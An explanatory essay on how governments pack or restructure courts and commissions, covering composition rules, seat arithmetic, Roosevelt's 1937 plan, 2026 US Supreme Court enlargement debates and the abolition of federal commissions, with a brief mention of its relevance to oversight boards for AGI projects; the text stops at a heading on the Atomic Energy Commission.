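# Packing and restructuring boards and courts to escape their composition rules

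## How composition rules work and the ways around them

Constitutional courts, regulatory commissions, judicial councils and company boards all have composition rules, which fix how many members a body has, how long they serve, what party or professional balance they must keep, or who selects them. These rules slow down a faction that wants control. But a government that cannot remove the members may still be able to change the rules, for instance by creating new seats and giving them to its supporters. Lawyers call this packing, a term that covers any change in a body's rules that gives one side control sooner than ordinary vacancies would. Restructuring is more drastic, because the government abolishes, merges or replaces the body, or strips it of powers, and sitting members lose office or power as a result. Anyone who designs a board to oversee a project building artificial general intelligence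 (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, faces the same problem.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has most of the standard composition rules. Its commissioners serve seven-year terms (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026), and by statute no more than three can belong to the same party (Smith, *Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026). There are usually five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other (BBC, *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). The president nominates them, and the Senate must confirm them.

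### What each rule prevents

A fixed number of seats on a board or court stops whoever appoints its members from adding new ones to outvote those already there. This is the simplest composition rule, and the others depend on it.

Staggered terms, which end in different years, stop a new government from filling every seat at once. If all the terms on a five-member board ended together, the government could fill every seat in one round of appointments. If one seat falls vacant each year instead, a government that starts with no supporters on the board can't fill a majority of seats until its third year. If its own term lasts four years, it controls the board only for the last part of that term.

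The best figures on the effects of staggered terms come from company law. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) describes the usual arrangement, in which a board of, for example, twelve directors is divided into three classes of four and shareholders elect one class a year. Companies defend this by saying that a director with a three-year term can stand up to the executives, and that at least two thirds of the board will always have some experience. Bebchuk and his colleagues think a company could get both benefits by gentler means. They give more weight to the delay for a hostile bidder, who has to wait at least a year and win two separate elections to take control of the board. Among all hostile bids for US companies from 1996 to 2000, they found none in which the bidder won control of an effectively staggered board through elections.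 They estimate that such a board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. They consider this harmful because the delay protected poor managers as well as good ones, and the targets' shareholders lost about 8 to 10% of value. An elected government with a fair mandate for change could make the same complaint about a staggered commission.

Balance requirements keep one party from holding all the seats, but they can still leave it in control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that most US commissions keep a party balance and still give the president's party a bare majority. That majority is enough to make decisions. The minority members can object in public, but they can block a decision only if the body also requires a supermajority, a share of votes above one half, that the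 larger party cannot reach alone.

Divided selection stops any one office from choosing every member. Several institutions may each name some of the members, or a selection body may propose candidates for another institution to appoint. But any participant can then hold up the process by refusing to act. *Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) finds that this makes deliberate obstruction more common where more actors take part. In the Czech Republic, President Václav Klaus declined to nominate constitutional judges, which severely restricted the Constitutional Court's work between 2003 and 2005.

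### Seven ways around

A government hindered by these rules can change them in roughly seven ways. Most of the examples come from Kosař and Šipulová's survey.

- Adding seats: in 1990 President Carlos Menem raised Argentina's Supreme Court from five judges to nine, which gave him four places to fill at once.
- Cutting seats: after the coup of 1966 Juan Carlos Onganía took the same court from seven judges to five.
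- Lowering the retirement age: an ordinance of 1977 in Bangladesh brought the age for judges down from 65 to 62 with immediate effect, and several justices lost their seats.
- Abolishing and recreating the body: in 1969 Egypt's government reorganized the judicial system and put judges through a reappointment process, in which 189 of them lost their posts.
- Changing the selectors: in 2017 Poland's parliament took over the choice of the judges who sit on the National Council of the Judiciary, a choice that judges had made until then.
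- Changing the voting threshold: a Polish law of December 2015 required a two-thirds majority for the Constitutional Tribunal's full-bench rulings, where a simple majority had been enough.
- Moving functions elsewhere: Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary proposed a new system of administrative courts, which would have taken disputes with the state away from the existing ones.

Several of these methods are slow on their own. New selectors, for example, matter only when a seat comes free, unless the same law also cuts short the sitting members' mandates (the fixed periods for which they lawfully hold office). Much therefore depends on the transitional rule, which determines what happens to sitting members when the law changes. In 1959 Britain introduced a retirement age of 75 for judges but applied it only to new appointees. Lord Denning, the last judge with life tenure, retired in 1982 at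 83. Kosař and Šipulová treat that reform as obviously legitimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could have used it to capture a court.

### Why packing means more than enlargement

In the United States, "court-packing" has mostly meant adding judges, because people associate the word with Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan. Kosař and Šipulová think this meaning is too narrow. They define court-packing as an irregular and actively driven change in the composition of an existing court that "creates a new majority at the court or restricts the old one". They sort the techniques into three strategies. Expanding adds judges. Emptying reduces the number who sit, by law, by blocking appointments or by keeping judges off cases. Swapping replaces judges without changing the court's size, and their leading example is lowering the retirement age.

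They count all three because adding judges is only one of many ways to get a friendly majority on a court. They note that outside the United States, many of the other ways have had different names, such as attacks on judicial independence or abusive dismissal. Even American history fits the wider definition better, since US politicians have tried four times to shrink the Supreme Court and succeeded twice. Motive is not part of the test, so a pension reform that produces a new majority as a side effect still counts. So does an enlargement whose new judges later turn out to be independent. Gradual growth, such as the Czech Supreme Administrative Court's increase from 13 judges to 33 between 2003 and 2020, does not count. That increase happened under several presidents and justice ministers, and the court's chief justice had to consent.

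The definition's weakness is the word "irregular", which Kosař and Šipulová use to mean contrary to constitutional norms, including unwritten conventions. They admit that the definition cannot settle whether the US Senate broke a convention when it confirmed Amy Coney Barrett shortly before the 2020 election, because people disagree about conventions. They also chose their cases for variety, so the list shows what governments have done but not how often. Nearly all the cases date from after 1945, and all concern top courts.

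Their scope is both wider and narrower than packing and restructuring taken together. Swapping includes abusive impeachments, prosecutions and even assassinations, none of which requires changing a composition rule. But they leave out abolition, mergers, new courts, lost jurisdiction and altered voting thresholds, which they classify as "court-curbing". That division seems reasonable for courts, but for regulatory boards it would leave out much of what matters, because a legislature can often abolish an agency with an ordinary statute.

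They also don't think that packing is always wrong. They give wide latitude to a government that is leading a transition to democracy or facing corruption throughout the judiciary. A government answering earlier packing may do only enough to cancel it out. One that merely wants a more representative or efficient court needs support across parties, a referendum or outside experts. Poland fails the test for answering earlier packing. In 2015 the outgoing government chose two constitutional judges too early, and its successor filled five seats instead of the two it was entitled to. They concede that this test has a gap, because if the first government packed the whole court, a proportionate answer is to pack the whole court again.

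### The arithmetic of adding seats

Suppose a body has n members, f of them friendly to the government, and a decision needs a share q of all seats. The government adds k seats and fills every one with a supporter. It now has f + k votes on a body of n + k, so it needs

f + k ≥ q(n + k).

Multiply out the right-hand side and collect the terms in k, and this becomes k(1 − q) ≥ qn − f. Dividing by 1 − q, which is positive for any rule short of unanimity, gives

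k ≥ (qn − f) / (1 − q).

Under a simple majority rule, the government needs more than half, so f + k > (n + k)/2, which reduces to k > n − 2f.

On a court of nine with three friendly judges, the government needs four new seats to win a simple majority, which gives it 7 votes of 13 (thirteen is also the size in recent proposals to enlarge the US Supreme Court). Three new seats would only produce a tie, 6 of 12. If the court decides by two thirds, the formula gives (6 − 3)/(1/3) = 9 new seats, and the government ends with 12 votes of 18. The two-thirds rule requires more seats because each new seat adds one friendly vote but raises the number of votes needed by two thirds of a vote, compared with half a vote under simple majority.

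A supermajority rule makes a court hard to take over but easy to paralyse. On the same court of nine, the six judges who don't side with the government are exactly two thirds and can rule against it. If the government adds one friendly judge, they are six of ten, which is too few. The government therefore needs nine new seats to win cases that require two thirds, but only one to stop losing them. Kosař and Šipulová similarly note that a government that goes from 5 of 13 judges to 7 of 15 is still in the minority but may now be able to block rulings. If the rule were 60%, for instance, the eight other judges would have enough votes on the smaller bench (61.5%) but too few on the larger one (53.3%).

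The same algebra supports their case for looking beyond enlargement. If a government with f friendly seats out of n abolishes r hostile ones, it needs f > (n − r)/2, or r > n − 2f, to gain a majority. This is the same condition as for adding friendly seats. With three friendly judges out of nine, abolishing four hostile seats gives the government 3 of 5. Swapping judges takes fewer changes, since replacing two hostile judges gives it 5 of 9, and it is less noticeable because the court stays the same size.

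All this assumes that the new members vote as a bloc and that the whole body decides together. Many courts sit in panels, where a majority depends on the number of judges on the panel. Hugo Chávez expanded Venezuela's Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 in a way that gave him a majority on every panel, including the one for elections. A party cap on the board also changes the calculation, because a government cannot fill every new seat with its own people unless it rewrites the cap too.

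The next government can add seats too. Once the first government has 7 of 13 seats, a successor friendly with the other six members needs only two more seats for a majority of 8 of 15. If the first side returns to power, it needs two more for 9 of 17. Later rounds therefore take fewer new seats than the first. Kosař and Šipulová cite a model by Adam Chilton and colleagues in which repeated packing takes the US Supreme Court to 23 justices within fifty years.

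### Firings and ordinary vacancies

Filling a seat that has become vacant in the normal way is not packing, even when it changes the majority. Donald Trump moved the US Supreme Court to the right when he replaced Anthony Kennedy with Brett Kavanaugh, but Kennedy had chosen to retire and the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate a replacement.

In March 2025 Trump removed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, however, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US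 central bank. The FTC still has five seats and a cap of three per party, so a president whose party already holds three can leave the other two empty but cannot fill them with members of his own party.

The firings did destroy the delay that staggered terms create. Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board "effective" only under three conditions: the staggering is in the company's charter, shareholders can remove directors only for cause, and shareholders cannot pack the board by adding seats and filling them. If any of these is missing, a buyer can take control of the board without waiting for terms to expire, so the staggering hardly matters. A commission whose members can be fired without cause fails the second condition, even if its statute carefully staggers their terms.

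### Whose consent

Their first condition leads to the question that matters in every case of packing or restructuring, which is what level of law set the composition rule and who had to consent to changing it. A US company can often establish a staggered board in either its charter or its bylaws, and the two normally work alike. But a charter amendment needs the approval of both the shareholders and the board, while either group can usually change the bylaws alone. A bidder who has won over the shareholders can therefore remove a staggered board set up in the bylaws without asking the directors. Some companies block this by requiring board approval or a two-thirds shareholder vote to amend the bylaws, which makes the bylaws nearly as hard to change as the charter.

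The rules of public bodies are ranked in the same way, with a constitution at the top, ordinary statutes in the middle and decrees or internal rules below. Putting a rule at a higher level is a form of entrenchment, which means making it harder to change than an ordinary rule of its kind. A careful drafter also checks whether the clause that sets the harder procedure is itself protected by that procedure (self-entrenchment). A higher level gives little protection against a group that can meet the harder procedure alone. Orbán's government enlarged Hungary's Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 by constitutional amendment, and it needed nobody else's consent because its own supermajority in parliament could pass one.

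## Roosevelt's 1937 court plan and the size of the US Supreme Court

Congress can change the size of the US Supreme Court by ordinary statute, whereas Hungary's government needed a constitutional amendment to enlarge its top court. The 1787 Constitution provides for "one supreme Court" whose judges serve during good behavior, but leaves the number of judges to Congress. Congress has changed that number seven times, counting a cut in 1801 that it repealed before it took effect (Bomboy, 2026, *Idea of changing the number of Supreme Court justices is hardly new*).

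| Year | Seats | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | 6 | Congress sets up the Court |
| 1801 | 5 | The outgoing Federalists try to limit Thomas Jefferson's appointments |
| 1802 | 6 | Jefferson's party repeals the cut |
| 1807 | 7 | Congress adds a seventh judicial circuit |
| 1837 | 9 | Congress adds more circuits, and Andrew Jackson gains two appointments |
| 1863 | 10 | Congress adds a tenth circuit during the Civil War |
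| 1866 | 7 | Congress cuts the Court under Andrew Johnson |
| 1869 | 9 | Congress restores the number after Johnson leaves office |

Most of the increases had a practical reason. Justices spent part of the year travelling a regional circuit to hear cases, so a new circuit needed another justice. The political motive is clearest in the two cuts. Craig, in *The Unfortunate Necessity of Court Packing to Stop America's Authoritarian Drift*, says that Congress acted in 1866 only to deny Johnson any appointments while he was obstructing Reconstruction, the rebuilding of the South after the war. That may be too simple, since Johnson signed the bill. Congress also let the Court shrink as seats became vacant instead of removing anyone, and eight justices were still sitting when it restored the number to nine.

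### The bill of 1937

The Supreme Court had had nine seats for 68 years when Franklin Roosevelt tried to change the number. Leuchtenburg (1966), in *The Origins of Franklin D. Roosevelt's "Court-Packing" Plan*, found a magazine report from January 1934 that people close to the president had mentioned a court of fifteen. The Court had not yet struck down any law of the New Deal, Roosevelt's program against the Depression. A year later the administration feared losing a group of cases about debts payable in gold, and a loss could have raised the country's debt by nearly $70 billion. Attorney General Homer Cummings told the cabinet that if the Court ruled against the government, Congress should immediately add enough justices to create a favorable majority. Roosevelt had suggested the same thing to his interior secretary that week. The government won by five votes to four, and the administration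 set the idea aside.

Then the defeats came. In May 1935 the Court struck down a pension law for railroad workers, five to four, and a central part of the National Industrial Recovery Act, unanimously. More followed in 1936. That November Roosevelt carried all but two states, and on February 5, 1937 he sent Congress a bill to reorganize the federal courts. (He had sent another plan in January, from the Brownlow committee, to absorb the independent commissions into executive departments.)

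The bill would have let the president appoint an additional judge for each federal judge on the same court who had reached 70, had served at least ten years and did not retire within six months. The Supreme Court could gain at most six justices, for a maximum of fifteen, and six of the nine sitting justices were over 70.

Three justices, Louis Brandeis, Benjamin Cardozo and Harlan Stone, usually voted to uphold New Deal laws. If none of the six older justices had retired, adding six supporters would have given the government nine of 15 votes. If all six had retired, including Brandeis, who was 80, the Court would have stayed at nine, and Roosevelt's six appointees would have formed a majority of eight with Cardozo and Stone. The bill therefore combined a threat to expand the Court with an invitation for the older justices to retire, and their retirement would have given Roosevelt the larger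 majority.

Roosevelt justified the plan on grounds of efficiency, saying that older judges were overworked and needed help. *Testimony of William G. Ross*, a statement the legal historian gave to a House subcommittee in May 2026, calls this a disingenuous attempt to hide a political plan. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes refuted the efficiency argument in a letter to Senator Burton Wheeler, writing that a larger Court would be slower, with "more judges to hear, more judges to confer, more judges to discuss". By then Roosevelt had largely moved on to his real argument. In a radio address in March, he told the public that the Court had to return to its proper place in the constitutional system, and that "the court itself can best undo what the court has done".

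In May the Senate Judiciary Committee voted ten to eight against the bill, and seven of the ten were Democrats. In its June report, the committee urged the Senate to reject the plan so firmly that nobody would propose anything like it again. Majority Leader Joseph Robinson tried to save a weaker version, under which the president could add one justice a year for sitting justices aged 75 or older. Several senators had promised him their votes personally, but those promises lapsed when he died on July 14. On July 22 the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which ended the attempt to enlarge the Court.

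### Why the bill failed

The plan failed even though Democrats held about three quarters of the Senate in 1937. In the standard account, which Braga (2019) describes in *The Other "Switch in Time"*, the Court made the plan unnecessary by upholding a state minimum-wage law in March, the Wagner Act, which protected union organizing, in April, and the Social Security Act in May. In a second account, the plan failed because Roosevelt refused to compromise while a deal was still possible. In some versions, he held out because he was expected to give Robinson a seat and wanted to appoint enough other new justices alongside him.

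Braga's explanation is that opponents turned the debate Roosevelt wanted, about efficiency and outdated rulings, into one about the rule of law. Organized labor was his main ally outside Congress, and its backing made the plan look like a favor to a political constituency. There were far fewer lawyers than union members (about 181,000 lawyers in 1940 against 8.7 million union members), but lawyers and bar associations had more authority on constitutional questions.

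Early polls support part of this. Weekly polls in the plan's first days mostly showed the public split evenly, 45% to 45%. An informal poll of senators in February found 32 in favor, 28 opposed and 35 uncommitted. The bill was in trouble before the Court upheld anything, which is hard to explain under the standard account. That account also has to explain why Roosevelt kept fighting until July, well after the Court had begun ruling his way.

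But Braga's explanation partly overlaps with the standard one. He reports that labor's support fell sharply after the Wagner Act ruling, so the Court's shift weakened the campaign even if it didn't decide the outcome. Ross adds that many longtime critics of the Court disliked the bill because it would have left judicial power intact and only changed who held it. Most plausibly, the plan started without a majority, and the spring rulings removed the best reason for wavering senators to take a political risk. How much weight each cause deserves remains a matter of judgment, because we can't know what would have happened if the Court had struck down the Wagner Act.

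Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Court faced no legal barrier. His party had the votes to pass a statute, but the Court stayed at nine justices because enough Democratic senators refused to support the plan.

### Whether the threat changed the rulings

The Court's shift in 1937 is the best-known case in which a packing threat may have worked without becoming law. In June 1936, Justice Owen Roberts joined a five-to-four majority that struck down New York's minimum wage for women. On March 29, 1937, after Roosevelt had announced his bill, Roberts joined a five-to-four majority that upheld a similar Washington State law in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. People soon jokingly called his change of vote the "switch in time that saved nine".

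The justices had already voted on *Parrish* in conference on December 19, 1936, about seven weeks before Roosevelt announced his plan. Roberts voted to uphold the law. Stone was ill, which left the Court tied at four to four, so the justices held the case until he returned in February and cast the fifth vote. Roosevelt had also kept his plan unusually secret. Leuchtenburg notes that even Robert Jackson, a senior government lawyer and later a justice, learned of it from a Philadelphia newspaper.

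So the bill did not cause Roberts's vote in *Parrish*. That conclusion covers only that vote and only the bill itself. The Court heard argument in the Wagner Act cases a few days after the announcement, and in the Social Security cases later still, so the December vote does not rule out the bill's influence on those decisions. The threat to pack the Court was also older than the bill. Magazines had printed talk of a fifteen-member court three years earlier, and in January 1935 the *New York Herald Tribune* wrote of loud "whispers" that Roosevelt would pack the Court if it got in his way. Moreover, Roberts cast his vote six weeks after a landslide election.

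There are also innocent explanations for Roberts's vote in *Parrish*. In a 1945 memorandum, he wrote that he had voted against the New York law because the state's lawyers had not asked the Court to overrule the precedent against them, though he was an interested party writing years later. He had also written a strongly pro-regulation opinion in 1934, before any New Deal law reached the Court, so his vote in *Parrish* was less of a conversion than the joke implies. But his record was mixed, since he joined the majority against railroad pensions in 1935.

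The evidence can establish when one vote was cast, but not what a justice would have done in a calmer political climate. The same problem applies to any body whose size a legislature can change. If the members give way to a threat, the legislature doesn't need to pass anything, and a survey of enacted laws will miss the case.

Ross thinks recurring proposals to curb the Court may be useful because they remind justices not to drift too far from public opinion. But he opposes enlarging the Court partly because the prospect of still more seats might intimidate it into changing its decisions. It is hard to see how such proposals could remind justices of public opinion without also intimidating them.

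The Court's size is again a political issue. On November 30, 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal warned the justices that striking down Connecticut's ban on AR-15-style rifles would encourage efforts to add seats, according to Chase Smith's *It Is Filled With A MAGA Majority* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times. The Court heard the case two days later. Earlier in November, Justice Samuel Alito had complained in a speech of a "mounting campaign" to change rulings by intimidation, according to *Sotomayor calls for SCOTUS to scrap 'legal theory'* (2026) in The Post Millennial, a partisan conservative outlet. If the Court upholds the ban, outsiders will be no better able to tell why than they were in 1937.

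### Thirteen seats

After 1937 the idea of enlarging the Court disappeared from national politics until the 2020 campaign. In 2021 Democrats introduced bills in both chambers for a court of thirteen, and a commission appointed by President Joe Biden took no position. Interest grew again in 2026 after *Louisiana v. Callais*, a six-to-three ruling that sharply limited the use of race in drawing electoral districts under the Voting Rights Act. Shorman reports in *House GOP attacks push to expand SupCo, counter conservative majority* that former Vice President Kamala Harris responded by calling for a discussion of reforms, including more seats. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Jim Clyburn endorsed enlargement in August. Talking Points Memo's *What Democrats Have, and Haven't, Said About Supreme Court Reform* identifies Clyburn as the first member of the Democratic House leadership to support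 four more justices.

Four new seats would be just enough to give the Court a liberal majority. Supporters also make a non-ideological argument. The country has thirteen federal circuits, and Representative Jamie Raskin argues that the number of justices traditionally matched the number of circuits. The editors of *The Wall Street Journal* replied that the practical link is gone because justices effectively stopped riding circuit in 1891. Somin (2026), in *Assessing Non-Packing Rationales For Increasing the Size of the Supreme Court*, proposes a good test for such arguments. Congress could match the number of circuits while roughly preserving the Court's ideological balance, so anyone who rejects that compromise probably wanted a new majority all along. Roosevelt's efficiency argument would have failed this test too.

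Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026, which brought enlargement of the Court closer, but it is still not likely soon. According to Smith, they will hold 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to keep debate open. President Donald Trump could also veto any bill, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers. On December 1 Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate majority from January, said the Court "needs a lot of change" but took no position on adding seats. Pete Aguilar, who chairs the House Democratic caucus, said in September that the caucus was not pushing for expansion. The thirteen-seat bill introduced in May has no cosponsors.

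The filibuster is the weaker of these two obstacles because the 60-vote threshold rests on the Senate's own rules, which a simple majority can reinterpret. Schumer said that his party would soon discuss changing it. The veto is stronger because it is in the Constitution. Unless Trump changes his mind or a large number of Republicans defect, a larger Court is not realistic until after the 2028 presidential election.

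Reformers also turn to adding seats because the alternatives are difficult. Several Democrats would prefer staggered 18-year terms, with a new justice every two years, which would reduce the stakes of each vacancy. But the justices' tenure is in the constitutional text, and Bomboy cites a 2023 Congressional Research Service opinion that a statute limiting it would probably be invalid, even for new justices. Ross observes that packing is in fashion partly because it needs no amendment. The framers protected the justices' tenure much better than their number, so adding seats, though less orderly, is easier to enact than term limits.

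### The Keep Nine amendment

Republicans have tried to close this gap with a constitutional amendment, which supporters call Keep Nine, that would fix the Court at one chief justice and eight associate justices. The House voted on it on September 2, 2026, under a procedure that skipped the committee stage. The vote was 212 to 206 in favor, short of the 279 needed for a two-thirds majority. Every Republican voted for it, and every Democrat except Don Davis of North Carolina voted against it (McNeil, 2026, *House fails to pass "partisan power grab by MAGA"*). The amendment would still have needed two thirds of the Senate and the approval of 38 states.

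The amendment's sponsor, Andy Biggs of Arizona, wanted nine justices "not because nine is a magic number" but so that politicians could not change the number, according to CBS News' *House rejects GOP constitutional amendment to limit Supreme Court to 9 justices* (2026). He said that disliking the justices was no reason for Congress to change the Court. Raskin answered that the number had always been up to the people's representatives and that nobody had given a satisfactory reason to freeze it now, according to Weiss in *GOP push to lock Supreme Court justices to 9 falters*. He also described the present majority as the product of a "right-wing capture of the court" (quoted in *House Democrats block GOP effort to lock Supreme Court at 9 justices*), and on that view the amendment would protect the captured majority.

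Biggs has the stronger argument about rules in general. A size that any governing party can change gives little protection to anyone, including the liberal majority that Democrats hope to have one day. Raskin's objection to the timing is also sound. Freezing the size of a body benefits whoever holds the majority at the time, and with life tenure the benefit can last for decades. People will see the freeze as a neutral safeguard or as the final step of a takeover depending on whether they think the current majority is legitimate.

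The amendment would also have let the president and Senate leave seats empty, because it fixed the number of seats but set no deadline for filling them. Republicans kept a seat empty through the 2016 election. In Boston 25 News' *Republicans rammed through Supreme Court nominees*, Schumer promises that Democrats will not let Trump put a "right-winger" on the Court, but he declined to say whether they would hold a vacancy open until after the 2028 election. Even if the Constitution required nine seats, the Court could still operate for two years with seven or eight justices.

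### Somin against expansion, and Craig for it

Somin, a libertarian law professor, opposes packing mainly because he expects it to escalate until it destroys judicial review, the courts' power to strike down unconstitutional laws. If Democrats turn a 6–3 Court into a 7–6 one, he argues, Republicans will add seats of their own when they can. Rulings would then lose their force, because the losing party could appoint enough new judges to reverse them.

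Ross shares the worry and adds that each round might need more justices than the last, since two can tilt a court of nine but not one of fifteen or twenty. But the number needed depends on the majority's margin, not the size of the court, so later rounds can take fewer justices, which strengthens Somin's case.

Craig accepts almost all of this. He calls packing a real harm that destabilizes the Court and invites retaliation, and he says he would have opposed it as recently as 2023. But he argues that "never" cannot be the right answer. If the Court declared Catholicism the established religion of the United States, the prescribed remedy would be impeachment, but conviction takes 67 senators, so 34 senators of the justices' own party could protect them. He thinks nobody believes the country would then have to submit. If so, the dispute is about what conduct by the Court would justify packing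 it, and whether this Court has gone that far.

He says it has, chiefly through the 2024 ruling that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution and through *Callais*. He concedes the Court has also ruled against Trump on tariffs, National Guard deployments and deportations. He takes 1866 rather than 1937 as his precedent because he thinks Congress was defending the constitutional settlement in 1866, while Roosevelt merely wanted his program upheld. But in 1866 Congress withheld appointments from a president and did not add justices to outvote those already on the bench, so 1866 is a better precedent for leaving Trump's vacancies open than for creating four new seats.

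Craig differs from most advocates of expansion in wanting it to be temporary. He would tie the new seats to broader reforms of the Court and entrench the whole settlement in a constitutional amendment, so that neither party could start another round. (Packing as a repair for earlier damage is also the problem that Hungary faced in 2026.)

The two steps need very different majorities, though. One party can add the seats by statute if it holds Congress and the presidency. The amendment needs two thirds of both chambers and 38 states, which means many votes from the party that has just lost its majority on the Court. Republicans might agree to it to avoid a credible threat of further packing, or they might wait for their turn. The Keep Nine vote suggests that agreement is unlikely, because a far simpler amendment attracted only one vote from the other side. If the second step fails, Craig's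 plan becomes the ordinary packing that he and Somin both condemn, and that risk is hard to remove because the seats are added first. Congress could reduce it by passing a statute that creates the new seats only once the states ratify the amendment, but then opponents could block the expansion too.

### Enlargement in the states

State legislatures have enlarged their supreme courts much more easily. In 2016 Arizona went from five justices to seven and Georgia passed a law to go from seven to nine, both under Republican governments that cited efficiency. KUER's *2 more justices* (2026) found that Arizona's court now issues slightly more rulings a year than before, and Georgia's slightly fewer. Several Arizona justices said the larger bench was less efficient in its first years because more people had to review each opinion, the same problem Hughes had predicted in 1937.

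Neither enlargement set off the spiral that Somin fears, but this is weak evidence against him because Republicans kept control of both legislatures for years afterwards and had no reason to retaliate against their own party.

Utah followed in 2026. Republican lawmakers took nine working days to pass SB134, which raised the state supreme court from five justices to seven, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it on January 31. It took effect at once because more than two thirds of each chamber had voted for it. The sponsor pointed out that Utah had had five justices since 1917, while its population grew from 500,000 to 3.5 million, and that the ten nearest states of similar size all had seven or nine. But on the first day of the session, Chief Justice Matthew Durrant had told legislators that his court had "essentially no backlog" and asked them to add judges to the lower courts, where the need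 was greater. Lawmakers also added some judges to those courts.

The legislature had recently lost major cases on abortion, redistricting and school vouchers, and Democrats called the bill an attempt to undermine the courts' independence. Senate President Stuart Adams answered that if judges don't make political decisions, as Durrant had said, it shouldn't matter who they are, an argument that would justify enlarging a court by any number of seats at any time.

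The new law added two seats to the openings Governor Cox already had. Two of seven seats are not a majority, so the law could not have transformed the court by itself. Gehrke (2026) reports in *The Republican overhaul of Utah's Supreme Court is complete* that the state Senate filled the last two vacancies on September 16 by near-unanimous votes, and that Cox has now appointed more justices than any governor in Utah's history.

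## Absorbing or abolishing US federal commissions

Congress creates federal commissions such as the FTC by statute, and it can abolish them the same way. The commissioners then lose their seats even if no one had grounds to remove them. For much of the twentieth century, presidents could start this process themselves through reorganization authority, which Congress delegated to them for a few years at a time. The president submitted a plan to move, merge or abolish agencies, and under most versions of the authority the plan took effect unless Congress objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) counts more than 100 such plans between 1932 and 1984, most of which took effect.

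### The Brownlow report and the 1939 compromise

Franklin Roosevelt had reason to want power over the commissions. He had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, over policy differences, and in May 1935 the Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor* that he had no right to do so. The next year he asked three specialists in public administration, led by Louis Brownlow, how to improve management of the executive branch. Their January 1937 report called the independent commissions a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government, because they made national policy and no elected official answered for it.

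The committee proposed to put the commissions inside departments and divide each commission's work between two sections. An administrative section would make policy and run programs under an official who answered to the department's secretary. A judicial section would decide individual cases. The department would provide the judicial section's budget and offices but have no say in its decisions.

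The proposal was a serious answer to a real problem, since it is hard to justify having the same people write rules, prosecute violations and judge the results. It would also have given Roosevelt most of the control over policy that the Supreme Court had just refused him. Congress received it a few weeks before his plan to enlarge the Court, and opponents treated both as attempts to concentrate power in the White House. In April 1938 the House sent the reorganization bill back to committee by 204 votes to 196.

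Roosevelt got a much narrower law in 1939. His reorganization plans would take effect after 60 days unless both houses objected, but the Act exempted about twenty bodies by name, including the FTC, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Reserve's board and the US Maritime Commission. Dearborn (2018), in *Foundations of the Modern Presidency*, argues that Congress rejected the theory of a unitary executive, which puts the whole executive branch under the president's control. In his view, Congress cautiously accepted instead that a president elected by the whole nation should have a larger part in making policy.

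Each Act was temporary, so Congress could reconsider the exemptions whenever it renewed the power.

| Act | When a plan took effect | Limits on abolishing agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Unless either house objected | No abolition of any agency |
| 1933 | After a waiting period, unless Congress passed an ordinary law against it | No abolition of departments |
| 1939 | Unless both houses objected | About twenty named bodies exempt |
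| 1945 | Unless both houses objected | A shorter list of exemptions |
| 1949 | Unless a majority of all members of either house objected | No commission exempt by name |
| 1977 | Unless either house objected | No abolition of independent regulatory commissions |
| 1984 | Only if both houses approved and the president signed | As in 1977 |

The 1939 rule favored the president more than any other except the 1933 one. Even if all 435 representatives had objected to a plan, it would still have become law if the Senate did nothing. The 1949 Act let either house stop a plan alone, and in return Congress dropped the list of exempt commissions. Former president Herbert Hoover wanted this. He chaired a commission on government organization that had urged Congress to revive the power.

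### The Maritime Commission, 1950

The Maritime Commission lost its exemption in this bargain and was abolished within a year. Congress had created it in 1936 to subsidize American shipping and regulate shipping rates and practices. Its five members served staggered six-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party.

In March 1950 Harry Truman sent Congress a plan to abolish the US Maritime Commission. He argued that a board of five was badly suited to running large shipbuilding and subsidy programs, which needed one responsible manager. Neither house rejected the plan, and it took effect on May 24.

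The commission's functions went to the Department of Commerce. A new three-member Federal Maritime Board took over regulation and subsidy decisions, and the secretary of commerce took over the rest through a Maritime Administration, which the board's chairman also headed. The board was independent of the secretary in regulatory cases, much as Brownlow had proposed for his judicial sections.

The five commissioners lost their offices when the commission was abolished, and none had a right to a seat on the new board. Truman could therefore fill the whole board at once, which the commission's staggered terms were meant to prevent. He chose Edward Cochrane, a retired vice admiral from outside the commission, as the board's chairman. The commission's chairman, Philip Fleming, became an under secretary of commerce.

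There is little sign that this was Truman's aim. The plan still allowed no more than two of the three members to come from the same party, and critics had for years attacked the commission's management of subsidies. That spring Truman also sent plans to move administrative powers from several other commissions to chairmen whom the president would choose. A single house could block a plan if enough of its members opposed it, and the Senate rejected those for the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the National Labor Relations Board. The plans for the FTC and the SEC took effect.

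In 1961 John F. Kennedy partly reversed the change with another plan, which restored an independent five-member commission for regulation but left the subsidies in the Commerce Department. He separated the two on the ground that one body should not both promote and regulate an industry. A much more important commission was later abolished over the same objection.

### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1975

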